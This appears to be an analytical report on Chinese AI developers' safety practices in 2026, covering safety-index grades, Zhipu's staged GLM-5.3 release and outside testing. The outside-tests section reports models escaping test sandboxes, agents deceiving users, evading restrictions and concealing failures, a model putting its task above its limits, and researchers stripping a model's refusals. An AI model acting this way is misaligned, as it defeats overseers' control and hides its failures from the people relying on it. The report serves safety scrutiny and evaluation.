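The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, directly compares Chinese developers with Western companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and asked seven experts to grade the companies in six areas. The table shows the overall grade and the grades in the three areas closest to the frameworks' subject, with the top-ranked company included for comparison. The numbers are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

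| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one American, one Chinese and one French company failed. Zhipu's and xAI's results are also much closer to each other than to Anthropic's.

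The institute advised all three Chinese companies to publish a full safety framework, do their own safety research instead of deferring to the government, and set up a whistleblower protection policy. It found that their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and that leaving the most extreme risks to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

The institute found some progress at two of them, Zhipu and Alibaba. It considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some ability to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. Alibaba had disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. The institute listed no progress at DeepSeek, xAI or Mistral.

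These grades depend partly on what a company chooses to reveal. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that answered the institute's questionnaire, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. The experts also chose their own weights for the evidence, so a difference of a few hundredths, such as the one between Zhipu and Alibaba, isn't meaningful.

The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Framework 2.0, the GLM-5.3 release and DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek's grade fell from a D in the previous edition to an F, and Zhipu's from a D to a D-. These drops may not reflect worse practices, because xAI and OpenAI also fell and the institute had added two indicators on incidents and military use. The grades are better used as a baseline for the second half of 2026.

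xAI's result shows why a published framework may not be enough to raise a grade. It had one, and it still failed overall. The institute complained that no procedure at xAI connected the crossing of a threshold to a decision about deployment. DeepSeek's policy does make that connection, since a model's level determines whether the company can publish the weights. On paper, then, DeepSeek has since dealt with a fault that the experts criticised at xAI, although it would still lack an independent auditor and a known whistleblower policy.

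### GLM-5.3, from announcement to download

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The company almost certainly expected some improvement, because it had let the model practise cyber tasks, as Axios reports.

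On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, the card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. That put it slightly ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, but remained well behind Fable 5 (78.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5). If DeepSeek's levels had applied, the CyberGym result would have pointed to L3 and the ExploitBench result to L2.

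Inferential Gap (2026), in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, describes the planned stages:

1. Customers of two of Zhipu's coding products could use the model from the day of the announcement.
2. Selected security partners would evaluate it in controlled settings.
3. Zhipu would open access through its API.
4. It would publish the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and red-teaming.

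Paying customers had the model before the partners had finished their work, so the delay applied more to the weights than to the use of the model. However, Zhipu let only vetted partners use the most sensitive features for exploiting flaws, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

On its own servers, Zhipu used one program to detect harmful requests and another to monitor the model's reasoning. Neither would protect downloaded copies, so for those the company relied on additional safety training, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests while still helping with defence and education. The extra two weeks were meant for checking whether this training worked.

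Zhipu also used the time to help defenders. It opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other maintainers' projects. When the weights came out, only projects whose maintainers had repaired flaws in those two weeks were better protected.

On 18 August, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) did not find the model's weights on Hugging Face or on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. The licence was stricter than the MIT License of GLM-5.2. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, some companies that host the model for others must pass a security review by Zhipu if their revenue exceeds a certain amount. This gives Zhipu a little influence over large hosting companies but has no effect on criminals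 who ignore licences.

The model's size is a more practical obstacle. Cornelißen gives the minimum requirement as 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. That keeps out casual users but not an organised group that can rent a server. In early September, Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads for the previous month.

### What evidence did Zhipu publish?

The model card reports how good GLM-5.3 is at finding and exploiting flaws, and explains at length how Zhipu measured this. It has no figures on how often the model refuses harmful requests, what the security partners found, or what changed during the two weeks. Zhipu may have published such results elsewhere. But Inferential Gap had written in August that how much Zhipu disclosed with the weights would be an important early test of its sincerity, and judging by the card, Zhipu did not pass it.

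The length of the delay between launching a model and publishing its weights is weak evidence of caution. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own services and published the weights 11 days later, giving no safety reason for the delay. Zhipu took 14 days, and Tencent later took 16 for Hy4. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer spent that time on a safety evaluation or was following an ordinary launch schedule. They could tell if the developer published an evaluation result that could have changed the release decision.

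Inferential Gap would have preferred no fixed date, as in Thinking Machines' approach, so that Zhipu could take as long as the evaluation and repairs required. Two weeks might have been enough, but Zhipu chose the date before it had the results.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the model's announcement that open-weight models with this level of cyber skill would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

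Anthropic then tested the published model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported on 1 October that GLM-5.3 could find flaws and develop complete attacks, and that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in some tests. Anthropic also found that it could weaken the model's refusals without much loss of ordinary ability. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, so its findings need independent confirmation. The finding about refusals is easy to believe, though, because researchers have repeatedly done the same to other open-weight models.

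The open-weight framework, published in November, would have required Zhipu to run this kind of test before release. Inferential Gap noted in August that the company had not said whether it would do so. Zhipu does not argue on the card that GLM-5.3 belonged in the framework's green zone even without its safeguards, though it may have had a good argument for this. For example, it could have argued that the model was still much weaker at writing exploits than the best closed models, or that defenders would gain more from it than attackers.

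So Zhipu carried out the steps that outsiders can see but left out the evidence that would justify them. This still improves on earlier practice. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), he took this as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated". Concordia AI published the open-weight framework with Zhipu three months later, so he is well informed but not disinterested.

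### Tests by outsiders

Other organisations have examined Chinese models, and their findings mostly concern loss of control. The table compares each finding with the documents that existed at the time.

| Model and date | What testers found | Frameworks already published | What they would have required of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, August 2026 | It got round the limits of a test environment | Framework 2.0 | Analysis of loss-of-control risk before release, and monitoring afterwards |
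| Several Chinese agents, by early October 2026 | They deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures | Framework 2.0; state framework 3.0 | The same analysis; the state framework only recommends measures |
| DeepSeek 4.1, November 2026 | It was safer than earlier versions, but sometimes put finishing a task above its restrictions | Framework 2.0; state framework 3.0 | The same analysis; from December, DeepSeek's own policy requires loss-of-control tests before weights are released |

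The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems during a test. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. The weights were public by the middle of August, so Moonshot could not have recalled the model.

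This is more serious than a poor score on a questionnaire, because the model exceeded a limit people had set for it. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face in July, so the failure is not unique to Chinese models. The finding also does not show that Kimi K3 would generally try to avoid human control, since a model can leave a test environment simply because that is the quickest way to complete its task.

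None of the documents would certainly have prevented the release. Moonshot never committed to following Framework 2.0. Of the two later documents, the open-weight framework does not analyse how openness affects loss of control, and DeepSeek's policy applies only to DeepSeek.

The October finding is based on a Reuters report, which The Indian Express summarises in a sentence. It describes similar behaviour in several Chinese agents and compares it with concerns about American systems. TC260 had named most of these behaviours only weeks earlier, on 14 September, in version 3.0 of the state framework, so developers would have had little time to respond. The models involved were probably already in use.

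Fangcun AI's assessment is the most favourable. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, it found that DeepSeek 4.1 was substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. The newspaper doesn't give figures for the improvement or name the areas that still lagged. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the remaining faults were common to large models. He also argued that the industry needs more third-party evaluation, which Fangcun provides.

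Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, offered an explanation for the faults. During reinforcement learning, a model can discover strategies that its developers did not expect. These count as skill in a game with clear rules, but in real use they may lead the model to cross boundaries people have set. Dong concluded that training alone cannot make a model safe, and that someone also has to monitor it while it runs. This is a problem for open-weight developers, who cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

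It is unclear whether DeepSeek had already applied its new rules to version 4.1. If it had, the rules would have required the model card to include any outside results, such as Fangcun's.

### Is practice changing?

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported finding no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's system card. It said the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but objected that a developer cannot know this without checking. Framework 1.0, published five months earlier, would have called for such a check. A year after the release, DeepSeek had a written policy that makes testing a condition of release.

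The other changes also fall within a few months. Between August and November 2026, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba filtered attack material out of their training data. In a July letter, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had announced plans to commit about 10 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion) to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. That is a lot of money for a young company, but Tang wrote the letter after a volatile week for Zhipu's shares, and investors were part of its audience. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Zhipu hires many people for this work.

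But there is also evidence that developers have often not acted on their promises. An independent tracker cited by Inferential Gap found no evidence that Zhipu had acted on any of the five areas of its Seoul commitments by the February 2025 deadline. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference that summer, reports that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If so, a voluntary framework will influence them less than a regulator's request.

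It is also uncertain how much of the change the frameworks caused. Zhipu staged its release before the open-weight framework appeared, and Tse and colleagues then used GLM-5.3 as an example, so in this case the practice helped shape the document. Inferential Gap gives other reasons for Zhipu's caution, which would have applied without any framework. They include fear of legal and reputational damage as models become more dangerous, and the money Zhipu raised on the stock market in January, which made safety work easier to afford.

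Chinese developers seem to have become more careful about releasing models with strong hacking skills since August 2026. Several companies accepted a delayed launch or a less capable model. There is less evidence of greater care about biological risk, and hardly any about loss of control beyond DeepSeek's written rules. Developers' safety reporting has improved less than their behaviour. Tencent's card for Hy4 is a real advance, but GLM-5.3, the most closely watched release of the year, came without the safety results others needed to judge it.
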